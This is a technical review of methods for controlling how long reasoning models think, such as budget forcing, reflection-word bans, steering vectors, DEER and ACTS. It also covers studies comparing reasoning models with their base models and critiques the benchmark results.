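*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a simple way to control the number of tokens in a model's reasoning trace by editing the text. A program ends the trace by inserting the end-of-thinking marker, or prolongs it by blocking that marker when the model tries to stop and appending "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to answer, but after the forced "Wait" it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

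Budget forcing improved the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with traces from a Google Gemini model. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. The AIME gain amounts to two problems out of 30. That gain leveled off at six forced continuations, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into loops.

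Muennighoff and colleagues compare methods by running each at several lengths and plotting accuracy f against thinking tokens. One of their measures is the average slope between all pairs of points:

scaling = average of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a), for b > a

A positive slope can come entirely from cutting traces short, so it doesn't show that forcing extra thinking helps. Suppose a model normally uses 8,000 tokens and scores 50%, and cutting its traces at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens lowers the score to 30% and 45%. The slopes between each pair of settings are 7.5, 3.3 and 1.25 points per thousand tokens, for an average of 4.0, although no setting beats the unmodified model. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the apparent scaling to such cuts. In its tests, appending "Wait" affected accuracy inconsistently. The models repeated their previous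 answer on most problems and switched back and forth between answers on some.

*Budget Internalization* (2026) tried the same intervention on a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a budget of about 4,000 tokens. Appending "Wait" made the model use more tokens but did not restore the benefit of longer thinking.

Steering can also lengthen traces, with similar results. Vitenko reversed the VERS vector, which normally steers away from doubt, and added it to Qwen3-1.7B at a quarter of the usual strength. Doubt paragraphs rose from 28.7 to 53.2 per answer and outputs grew 35% longer, while accuracy changed by −0.6 points (95% interval −3.5 to +2.3). At full strength, 55% of answers hit the token limit.

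### Banning or penalizing reflection words

NoWait makes it almost impossible for a model to write reflection words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, collected frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. Their list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "check", as well as everyday words such as "but", "now" and "maybe". For each model, they found all tokens that contain one of these words, removed false matches by hand (such as "Ohio" for "oh"), and set the logits of the remaining tokens to a large negative number. The table shows percent accuracy without and with the ban, and the tokens saved.

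| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (30% saved) | 73.3 → 71.3 (16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (29%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (14%) |

These are good results for competition problems, where most steering methods lose accuracy. The ban did worse on visual reasoning. On EMMA-mini, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking used 60% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

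Chen and colleagues compared SEAL with a penalty like TIP's, which is milder than a ban. They applied the penalty to both reflection and transition words, and tried lowering the logits by 1, 3, 10 and 20. A reduction of 3 generally worked best. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500, with average tokens in parentheses.

| Model and decoding | Unmodified | Penalty | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, greedy | 67.0 (4,526) | 76.6 (3,340) | 78.0 (3,154) |
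| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, greedy | 85.8 (3,389) | 87.4 (2,807) | 89.4 (2,661) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, greedy | 90.4 (2,113) | 89.4 (1,966) | 91.0 (1,716) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, sampling | 79.9 (4,021) | 80.3 (3,218) | 81.6 (2,976) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, sampling | 89.7 (3,334) | 90.3 (2,831) | 91.3 (2,695) |
| QwQ-32B, sampling | 91.1 (3,650) | 92.1 (3,150) | 92.5 (3,160) |

SEAL has the highest accuracy in every row. Under greedy decoding, however, the penalty alone improves the smallest model by 9.6 points, compared with 11 for SEAL, so most of that gain doesn't require access to hidden states. With sampling, SEAL leads by only 0.4 to 1.3 points, and for QwQ-32B it saves no more tokens than the penalty. With three runs of 500 problems, differences of about one point could be due to chance. On LiveCodeBench, SEAL's lead under sampling is larger, at 1.3 to 4.0 points. There, SEAL improves both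 the 7-billion-parameter model and QwQ-32B by 6.6 points, while the penalty improves them by 4.1 and 5.3 points.

Chen and colleagues argue that steering suppresses reflection itself, while a penalty suppresses only particular words. When they penalized words like "wait" and "alternatively", the models wrote more reflections and transitions that used other phrases, such as "let me double-check" or "another approach is". SEAL reduced these as well. This is a limitation of short word lists, but the comparison gives SEAL an advantage because the rules that label examples for its vector already include phrases such as "let me check" and "another approach".

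In Vitenko's tests, Qwen3-1.7B got around a ban in another way, by switching languages. In the ellipse problem where steering left one geometric check, a ban on English doubt words also removed every doubt paragraph that the script could detect, but the model continued in Chinese, writing the equivalent of "But let me check carefully once more". The ban reduced the output from 3,682 tokens to 3,147, while VERS at half strength reduced it to 2,603.

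### Turning thinking off with a prompt

An instruction or an empty thinking block in the prompt switches hybrid models such as Qwen3 to a non-thinking mode. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested whether this mode stops the reasoning. They compared Qwen3-8B in both modes with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. The table shows percent accuracy, with average tokens in parentheses.

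| Test set | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.8 (4,384) | 82.9 (958) | 59.9 (703) |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 (11,395) | 24.0 (4,062) | 6.7 (1,729) |
| GPQA | 59.1 (7,451) | 47.9 (1,365) | 30.2 (775) |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still generated longer responses than the ordinary model and sometimes used reflection words in its visible answer. On MATH-500, its responses contained 646 of these words in total, compared with 83,703 with thinking on and none for the ordinary model. So the prompt removes over 99% of these words but leaves some of the reasoning.

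A language model judge found reasoning in 92 to 100% of the answers written with thinking off. This is weaker evidence that thinking has leaked into the answer, because the example prompt asks the model to reason step by step. An ordinary model's worked solution might get the same label, so the judge should also have rated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The effect of the prompt also depends on the model. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) compared nine existing approaches, one of which fills the thinking block with ready-made text, such as a statement that the thinking is finished. On MATH-500, this lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 93.0% to 78.0% and its token use by 81%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.2%, but its output also grew, from 3,462 to 3,550 tokens. On AIME 2025, its output grew by 25%. The larger model apparently reasoned after the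 thinking block instead of inside it.

### Reading a plot of accuracy against tokens

One method is clearly better than another if it is more accurate and uses fewer tokens. If it saves more tokens but loses more accuracy, those two results alone don't show which is better.

A useful reference is a random mixture of thinking and not thinking. If a share s of questions gets full thinking and the rest gets none, the expected accuracy and token use are both weighted averages:

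accuracy = s·A₁ + (1 − s)·A₀

tokens = s·T₁ + (1 − s)·T₀

A₁ and T₁ are the results with thinking, and A₀ and T₀ are the results without it. Varying s gives a straight line between the two points, so a method below the line is worse than choosing at random which questions to think about.

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, provide data for this comparison. They tested three methods that control thinking while the model writes:

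- DEER asks for a trial answer when the model writes a word like "Wait". According to Tan and colleagues, it measures confidence in that answer with the same geometric mean that ReBalance uses for each step. If the highest next-token probabilities are 0.99 and 0.90, the confidence is √(0.99 · 0.90) ≈ 0.94, just below DEER's usual threshold of 0.95, so the model discards the trial answer and continues. With 0.99 and 0.97 it would stop.
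- Budget Guidance uses a small auxiliary predictor to steer the choice of each token towards a given thinking budget.
- ACTS, Xia and colleagues' own method, uses a second language model as a controller. At each paragraph, the controller reads the trace and the remaining budget and picks one of seven strategies, such as "plan", "explore", "check" or "conclude". It then writes the opening words of the next paragraph, for example "Wait, let me verify", and the reasoning model continues from there.

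The controller is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers first fine-tuned it on DeepSeek-R1 traces that a language model had annotated with strategies and opening phrases, then trained it by reinforcement learning. If b is the share of the budget left at the end, negative when the trace overruns, the reward is

1 + 0.5·min(b, 0) for a correct answer

−0.5·|b| for a wrong answer

A correct answer that overruns the budget by 20% gets a reward of 0.9. A wrong answer with 40% of the budget left gets −0.2, which discourages the controller from stopping early on hard questions. In practice, small deviations from the budget carry no penalty.

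The table shows percent accuracy and the average number of tokens. The number in parentheses, calculated from the first two rows, is the accuracy that a random mixture of thinking and not thinking would reach with the same average number of tokens.

| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 92.6 at 4,339 | 51.3 at 13,031 | 97.2 at 5,474 | 76.0 at 14,880 |
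| No thinking | 78.8 at 730 | 25.3 at 3,944 | 86.0 at 1,112 | 30.0 at 6,475 |
| DEER | 77.8 at 2,029 (83.8) | 50.0 at 9,411 (40.9) | 95.6 at 4,941 (95.8) | 70.0 at 11,873 (59.5) |
| Budget Guidance | 82.8 at 2,294 (84.8) | 50.7 at 11,694 (47.5) | 88.0 at 1,865 (87.9) | 44.0 at 8,395 (40.5) |
| ACTS | 85.2 at 1,866 (83.1) | 60.0 at 8,200 (37.5) | 95.2 at 3,448 (92.0) | 73.3 at 11,198 (55.8) |

On MATH-500, DEER and Budget Guidance do no better than the mixture, and in the 7-billion-parameter model they do worse. On AIME, all three methods beat the mixture, partly because skipping the thinking lowers accuracy so much there. ACTS beats the mixture in all four columns, although it loses 7.4 points on MATH-500 in the smaller model.

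Xia and colleagues ran ACTS at many budgets but report only one result for each competing method, which may not be that method's best. They also did not compare ACTS with steering vectors. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, SEAL saved 19% of tokens on MATH-500 and gained 1.6 points in Chen and colleagues' sampling runs, while ACTS saved 57% and lost 7.4 points. Using ACTS on a random third of the questions would also save about 19% but lose about 2.5 points, so SEAL looks better. However, ACTS with a looser budget might lose less than that, and the two studies used different set-ups. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same problems, with SEAL at several strengths and ACTS at several budgets.

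### VERS, SEAL, DEER and word bans on one model

Vitenko directly compared steering with simpler controls on Qwen3-1.7B, using 400 MATH problems, four attempts per problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The token counts include DEER's discarded trial answers, because omitting them would understate the method's token use.

The word ban in this comparison is similar to NoWait but covers only eight doubt words. One version blocks them everywhere, and the other blocks them only at the start of a paragraph, where VERS also steers. The last column divides the accuracy loss by the tokens saved. This ratio makes methods with different savings easier to compare, since using a method on a random half of the questions would halve both the loss and the savings and leave the ratio unchanged.

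| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) | Points lost per 10% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.6 | 0.5 |
| SEAL, default | 16.4% | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.9 | 0.8 |
| SEAL, tuned strength | 18.6% | −1.8 | 0.9 |
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.1 | 1.0 |
| Ban at paragraph openings | 24.8% | −2.6 | 1.1 |
| Ban everywhere | 30.5% | −5.1 | 1.7 |

VERS ranks first or fifth here, depending only on its strength. Someone who tested VERS only at full strength would conclude that DEER is better, because DEER saves 5.4 percentage points more tokens with about the same accuracy. At half strength, VERS saves 7.9 points fewer tokens than DEER but loses 1.3 points less accuracy, though the interval for the accuracy difference includes zero (−0.3 to +2.9).

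The intervals are too wide to rank most of the methods with confidence. For example, SEAL at its default setting could lower accuracy by as much as 2.4 points or raise it by as much as 0.3. Half-strength VERS does save clearly more tokens than tuned SEAL or the ban at paragraph openings, and its accuracy isn't clearly different from either. Banning words like "But" and "However" everywhere lowers accuracy the most, perhaps because they also have ordinary uses inside a derivation. VERS is Vitenko's own method, but the plan for these tests specified the half-strength setting and the pairwise criteria in advance.

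Users who can check answers automatically could instead compare methods by tokens per accepted solution. Vitenko tried each method twice, followed by two unsteered attempts if neither answer was correct, and divided the total tokens by the number of accepted solutions. The result was 13,084 tokens per solution without any intervention, 11,084 with SEAL, 9,688 with half-strength VERS and 9,083 with DEER. In this setting a method's wrong answers lead to extra attempts instead of lower accuracy, which favors DEER because it saves more tokens.

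A prompt is the easiest control to apply. On the full GSM8K test, asking Qwen3-1.7B to solve problems concisely and avoid repetition saved 34.9% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while full-strength VERS saved 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On a subset of 322 questions that included every one the model had failed in earlier attempts, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points, and VERS scored 2.8 points below the prompt. On MATH-500, the prompt saved 23.9% of tokens and lost 1.8 points, while VERS saved 31.3% and lost 3.1 points. Vitenko did not test the two together.

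### Access, cost and speed

The controls differ more in what they require than in how well they perform:

| Control | Access while the model writes | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for brevity | None | Wording the request |
| Budget forcing | Editing the trace | Choosing a length |
| Word penalty or ban | Next-token scores | Word list and penalty size |
| DEER | Editing the trace, next-token probabilities | Confidence threshold |
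| ACTS | Editing the trace | Training a second model |
| SEAL | Hidden states at one layer | Labeled traces, layer and strength |
| VERS | Hidden states at one layer | Training a natural language autoencoder, then choosing a strength |

Adding a vector takes almost no time, and banning words should take similarly little. On 50 MATH-500 problems, SEAL reduced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average time per problem from 94.6 to 63.5 seconds, slightly more than the reduction in tokens would suggest. Each new token takes longer to generate in a very long trace, so avoiding such traces reduces both the number of tokens and the average time per token.

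DEER is slower because it repeatedly interrupts the trace. In Xia and colleagues' tests, it generated only about half as many tokens per second as the unmodified models. At that speed, Qwen3-8B would take about 1.8 times as long on MATH-500, where DEER saved less than 10% of tokens. When ACTS and the unmodified models each ran on eight GPUs, ACTS's speed was within 1% of the original for Qwen3-8B and within 11% for the 7-billion-parameter model. ACTS needed about 74% of the unmodified models' computation for these two, but 99% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, because its controller is larger than that model.

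None of these controls changes the reasoning model's weights, so users can turn them off at any time. Turning them off partway through a trace doesn't fully undo their effects, because the text already written remains. With steering, the altered hidden states also stay in memory, where later tokens can attend to them. Vitenko measured the effect of these stored states by processing 789 steered answers again with and without the vector. Apart from the tokens directly after a steered paragraph break, 99.1% of token probabilities changed by less than 20%, so most of the lasting influence comes from the text.

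Users who can't modify hidden states could still benefit from steering by training a model on steered traces. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its shortest correct steered traces. Without further steering, the fine-tuned model used 33.2% fewer tokens on 1,000 MATH problems and lost 0.9 points. Training on the shortest correct unsteered traces instead saved only 0.2%, so the shorter style came from steering. Unlike with a steering vector, the strength of the effect can't be adjusted after training.

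### Controls on hard problems

VERS and SEAL lost accuracy on the 128 competition problems, and so did simpler controls. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, with the tokens saved in parentheses.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DEER | −2.2 (7.6%) | −2.7 (8.5%) |
| SEAL, default | −4.3 (3.7%) | −2.1 (6.3%) |
| Ban at paragraph openings | −6.5 (12.6%) | −2.6 (13.1%) |
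| VERS, main strength | −7.0 (14.1%) | −3.2 (11.1%) |

Steering has no visible advantage here. In Qwen3-8B, the ban saved slightly more tokens than VERS and lost slightly less accuracy. In Qwen3-1.7B, DEER did better than SEAL on both measures. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, and the intervals for DEER in the smaller model and SEAL in the larger one include zero.

These losses are larger than those NoWait caused in 32-billion-parameter models, where AIME accuracy changed by −2.2 to +2.0 points. The larger models may need fewer of the checks that a ban removes, or may reword them more easily. But Vitenko's steering vector lowered a 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems by 5.6 points, so size alone may not prevent such losses. Testing a steering vector and a word ban on the same large model, at settings that save the same number of tokens, would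 show whether the difference comes from the models or the type of control.

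## Comparisons of reasoning models with their base models

Steering can show that a reasoning model has a direction for backtracking, but not where the direction came from. Reasoning training might create it, or might teach the model to respond in a new way to a direction the base model already had. To find out, researchers have taken directions from one model and used them to steer the other, and have measured how small a change to a base model gives most of the benefit of training.

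### A backtracking direction from a base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) took a direction from the base model Llama-3.1-8B and added it to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made from that base model. They had the distilled model write traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtrack. They then ran these traces through both models and recorded the hidden states at layer 10 of 32.

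Each model's vector is a difference of means computed from hidden states 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking starts. This window is usually at the beginning of the previous sentence, before the model writes "Wait". Vectors from this window steered better than vectors from the backtracking itself.

The researchers measured backtracking by the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm". The base model's vector increased this share in the distilled model about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

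The two models' backtracking vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Ward and colleagues conclude that both models share a representation, which only the distilled model uses to start backtracking. But fine-tuning may leave most of a model's representations roughly unchanged, so vectors for unrelated properties of the text might be just as similar. Cosine similarities for other behaviors, such as deduction, would show whether 0.74 is unusual.

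The base model's vector also comes from text that the distilled model wrote. It may represent a feature of passages that tend to precede backtracking, such as a tentative claim or a new candidate answer. A base model could learn to represent this from ordinary text without any habit of rechecking.

Base Llama's lack of response to steering may depend on the text it is continuing, since Zhu and colleagues' pretrained Qwen model reflected much more often when it continued R1-Distill traces. Steering base Llama while it continues such traces would be a better test of whether it can respond.

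### Noise, keywords and a failed detector

Ward and colleagues compared their vector with five other interventions on the distilled model:

- adding the overall mean of the hidden states
- adding random Gaussian noise
- adding a multiple of each hidden state to itself
- adding a vector for deduction
- adding a vector for restating the task

The backtracking vector had by far the largest effect, but random noise also noticeably increased the share of "Wait" while the text stayed coherent. A reasoning model may therefore write "Wait" more often when almost anything disturbs its hidden states, so a small increase after steering is weak evidence that the vector represents backtracking.

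The researchers computed the vector's direct effect on the logits to check whether it simply promotes the word. The base model's layer-10 vector did not noticeably promote tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did promote them but were worse at steering. The layer-10 vector must therefore work mostly through computation in later layers.

Counting keywords probably exaggerates how much the behavior changes. GPT-4o classified 63% of sentences with the keyword as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest steering strength. The researchers themselves judged about 83% to be backtracking, and they noticed that GPT-4o sometimes labeled backtracking as uncertainty.

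The direction also failed as a detector of backtracking. In unsteered traces, many hidden states lie along it when no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks when they don't. Steering with it works at moderate strengths but not at low ones. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model combines several signals, which could explain both results. For example, a model might backtrack when three signals, each usually between 0 and 2, add up to more than 3. Any one signal would then predict backtracking poorly. Adding 3 to it would nearly always trigger backtracking, but adding 0.3 rarely would.

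### A base model steered by a reasoning model

Venhoff and colleagues tried to rebuild a reasoning model's performance inside its base model. In their hybrid, the base model writes the answer, the reasoning model's features decide when to steer it, and learned vectors supply the behavior. The method starts from their taxonomies of 5 to 15 sentence categories:

1. The reasoning model answers about 9,800 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, using at most 2,048 tokens each.
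2. The base model reads these answers. The researchers mark every token where its most likely prediction differs from what the reasoning model wrote.
3. The SAE assigns each marked token to a category, based on the reasoning model's hidden state.
4. The researchers train one vector per category, and a small network that sets the steering strength, so that the base model predicts the reasoning model's token at the marked positions.
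5. On test questions, the reasoning model reads the text as the base model writes it. Its features determine which tokens to steer and which category's vector to use.

If v_c is the vector for category c, a steered hidden state becomes

h' = h + α(h, c)·v_c

where the strength α depends on the base model's current state. The base model's weights do not change.

The result is reported as the gap recovered, the share of the accuracy difference between the two models that the hybrid closes:

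gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

On MATH-500, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.0%, the hybrid 66.4% and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 97.5%. The hybrid therefore recovered (66.4 − 61.0)/(97.5 − 61.0) = 14.8% of the gap between the other two models.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models and report that hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the RL-trained models (four sizes of Open-Reasoner-Zero) but only 11% for distilled ones. The 11% seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, because the four purely distilled models average about 8.5%. If so, the hybrid recovered very roughly 20% for QwQ-32B.

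The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms the base model already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. They also found that the final training loss for the vectors was much lower for the RL-trained models.

The RL-trained hybrids also needed less steering. On MATH-500, the average share of steered tokens was 5 to 12% for the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, compared with 12 to 23% for the distilled models and 23% for QwQ-32B.

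One MATH-500 problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B gets this wrong without steering. When steered with vectors from the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero, it first uses a program to get an answer of 1, then writes that this seems too low. It tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and gets the correct answer, 17. The steered tokens fall into six categories, such as "Performing Calculations" and "Problem Decomposition", none of which is named for checking. The base model may have supplied the recheck itself once the vectors had led it to work in this style, or the vectors may have effects that their labels don't describe.

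### From the preprint to the published claim

A preprint from October 2025, which covered four distilled models and QwQ-32B, made the broader claim that reasoning models in general learn when to use abilities their base models already have. It suggested that this might also explain why distillation works. The 2026 version, which adds four RL-trained models, draws the opposite conclusion about distillation.

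The results for the distilled models changed as well. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Version | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1% |
| 2026 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8% |

Most of the drop comes from the hybrid, whose gain over the base model fell from 15.2 points in the preprint to 5.4 points in the later version. The reasoning model's higher score also contributed, but if that model had still scored 86.0%, the 2026 hybrid would have recovered only 21.6% of the gap between the base and reasoning models.

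The preprint's method tried several steering strengths for each steered token and kept the resulting token with the highest probability under the reasoning model. The reasoning model therefore affected the wording as well as the behavior. It has less influence over the text in the 2026 version, where the small network sets the steering strength from the base model's hidden state.

The preprint's best result on MATH-500 was for QwQ-32B, where the hybrid recovered 91% of the gap. The researchers changed parts of this hybrid to see which mattered, but every variant kept its general steering vector, which did not depend on the category. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

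| Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

Applying the right vectors in the right places adds about 7 points, which supports the claim that both the choice of vectors and their placement matter. But the general vector alone provides 13.4 points of the full hybrid's 21-point gain, so nearly two thirds of the gain required no choice between reasoning behaviors.

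The baselines were also somewhat unstable. The preprint lists the same base model at 59.4% in one row and 63.4% in another. With a gap of about 25 points, a 4-point difference in the baseline can considerably change the share of it recovered.

### Does high recovery mean the base model already knew how?

The reasoning model does a lot of work in the hybrid, because it reads every token and chooses where to steer. The preprint argues that 15 vectors hold too little information to dictate answers to hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors themselves, but the sequence of choices also carries information. Suppose the reasoning model steers 12% of tokens and uses 15 categories equally often. Each token then carries up to

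−0.12·log₂(0.12/15) − 0.88·log₂(0.88) ≈ 1.0 bit

A 500-token solution could therefore carry up to about 500 bits, and ten bits are enough to specify a three-digit answer. The real amount is lower, because some categories are much more common than others and the timing is partly predictable. There is no evidence that answers pass through this channel, but steady hints about what to do next could raise accuracy without changing the base model's abilities. Choosing the categories with a classifier that uses only the base model's hidden states would test this.

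The vectors also come from the reasoning model's text, since the researchers optimized them to make the base model predict that text. Such a vector could work through a dormant direction, which the base model doesn't normally use. Success would then show that the base model can be pushed into the behavior, but not that it has a mechanism for it.

A simple instruction might have produced some of the gain attributed to the vectors. In the 2026 tests, the base model and the hybrid got only a bare question-and-answer prompt, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. The researchers chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. Giving the unsteered base model the same step-by-step instruction would separate the effect of the vectors from that of prompting.

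### Does low recovery mean distillation adds new mechanisms?

A hybrid can also recover little because its vectors are poor. The answers used to train the vectors stop at 2,048 tokens, but two R1-Distill models averaged well over 3,000 tokens per answer on MATH-500 in Chen and colleagues' sampling runs. Many of the distilled models' answers were probably cut off before the rechecking that follows the first proposed answer.

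The choice of categories points to the same problem. With R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, 82% of steered tokens used the vector for restating the problem, and 17% used one for remarks about the model's own thinking. Less than 1% used any other vector, so steering gave this hybrid almost no help with calculation. By comparison, the most common category for the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero made up 37% of its steered tokens.

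The preprint's hybrid recovered 58.2% of the gap for the same 14-billion-parameter distilled model, which shows that recovery depends heavily on how researchers train and apply the vectors. The result doesn't prove that the base model had the missing abilities, because the preprint's method gave the reasoning model more influence.

The loss has a similar limitation, because unfamiliar wording alone would make the target tokens harder to predict, even if the reasoning behind them were the same. Open-Reasoner-Zero's traces developed from text its base model could write, while the distilled models imitate DeepSeek-R1, whose style may be less familiar to their base models.

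### Training only the added vectors

Another way to test what reinforcement learning changes is to freeze the base model's weights and train only steering vectors. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one vector, initialized at zero, at the end of each layer. They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct boxed answer. The same vectors apply at every token, so no outside model is needed to determine when to steer.

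The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500 after training on MATH, with the gap recovered calculated as above.

| Model | Before training | All weights trained | Only vectors trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 92% |

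Much of the gain for the weakest models may come from learning the answer format. Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 1.5% here, but Zhu and colleagues measured 27.5% for the same model on the same problems. A correct answer gets no credit if it is outside the required box, and a constant steering vector could be enough to make the model box its answers.

Sinii and colleagues take their results as support for the view that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills. They cite *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Shah, Rushton and colleagues, 2025) among earlier evidence that the necessary skills are already present after pretraining. The reflection that Zhu and colleagues found in a pretrained Qwen model also fits this view. But the argument from steering vectors assumes, as the researchers state, that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. A trained vector might instead move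 hidden states to places that ordinary text never reaches, where the model could behave in new ways.

In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) examined what the trained vectors do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, averaged over six mathematics sets, was 43.8% after training all the weights, 42.9% after training a vector at every layer, and 40.0% with a single vector at layer 14.

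The last layer's vector reached 29.4% on its own, mostly by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step", and its effect was weaker. The opening word seems to select a style of answer. In the distilled models that Lin and colleagues tested, the same opening shortened the traces and lowered accuracy.

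The share of the gap recovered in this experiment also depends heavily on the baseline. The untrained Qwen model scored 14.3% with sampling and 24.8% with greedy decoding. The last layer's vector recovers (29.4 − 14.3)/(43.8 − 14.3) = 51% of the gap when measured from the sampling score, but only 24% when measured from the greedy score. Part of the gain from training therefore comes from choosing the next token more reliably, which greedy decoding does without training.

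The vector at the second-to-last layer has a different effect. It works mainly through the final MLP and promotes words for steps, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", as well as line breaks and the markers that open Python comments. This could keep the model working instead of finishing early. The vectors at different layers don't all implement one direction, since the effect of an early vector becomes nearly perpendicular to the later layers' vectors as it passes through the model.

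If the vectors amplify features from pretraining, they should also work in related models. Sinii and colleagues found that this is partly true. Vectors trained on base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 55%, and vectors from the mathematics model made the instruction-tuned model worse.

Small additions to a model's activations also work outside language. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that vectors trained by reinforcement learning improved an image generator more than tuning its weights did. The success of vectors may therefore have more to do with how reinforcement learning changes neural networks in general than with reasoning.

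None of the studies of trained vectors counted how often the models backtracked or reflected. "To" and "Step" are words that open ordinary worked solutions, so higher accuracy in these studies does not show that the vectors brought out the rechecking found in long reasoning traces.

### Adding a direction that responds to the input

A constant vector pushes equally at every token, but a rank-1 LoRA can learn when to push. For a weight matrix W with input x, it changes the output to

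Wx + (a·x)b

A rank-1 LoRA adds a vector b in proportion to a·x, where x is the layer's input and training sets both a and b. It is therefore a steering vector with a learned rule for when and how strongly to apply it.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 LoRA for each of 448 weight matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Together, the LoRAs have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. The training used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, with no reinforcement learning. The table shows percent accuracy.

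| Test set | Before training | Rank-1 LoRA | All weights trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

A very small change can therefore produce most of the benefit of this kind of distillation, so the 11% in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment looks less like a limit on what small changes can do. Their hybrids use at most 15 vectors, while the LoRA has 448 pairs whose timing and effect are learned together. The comparison is limited because Ward, Riechers and Shai started from an instruction-tuned model that already solves 83% of MATH-500. They also trained on only 1,000 traces and acknowledge that models trained on more data probably learn mechanisms theirs lacks.

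The changes to the MLPs matter most for the model's performance. Removing all the changes to attention still left the model better than it was before training, but removing all the changes to the MLPs made it perform poorly on every test and fall below its original score on one.

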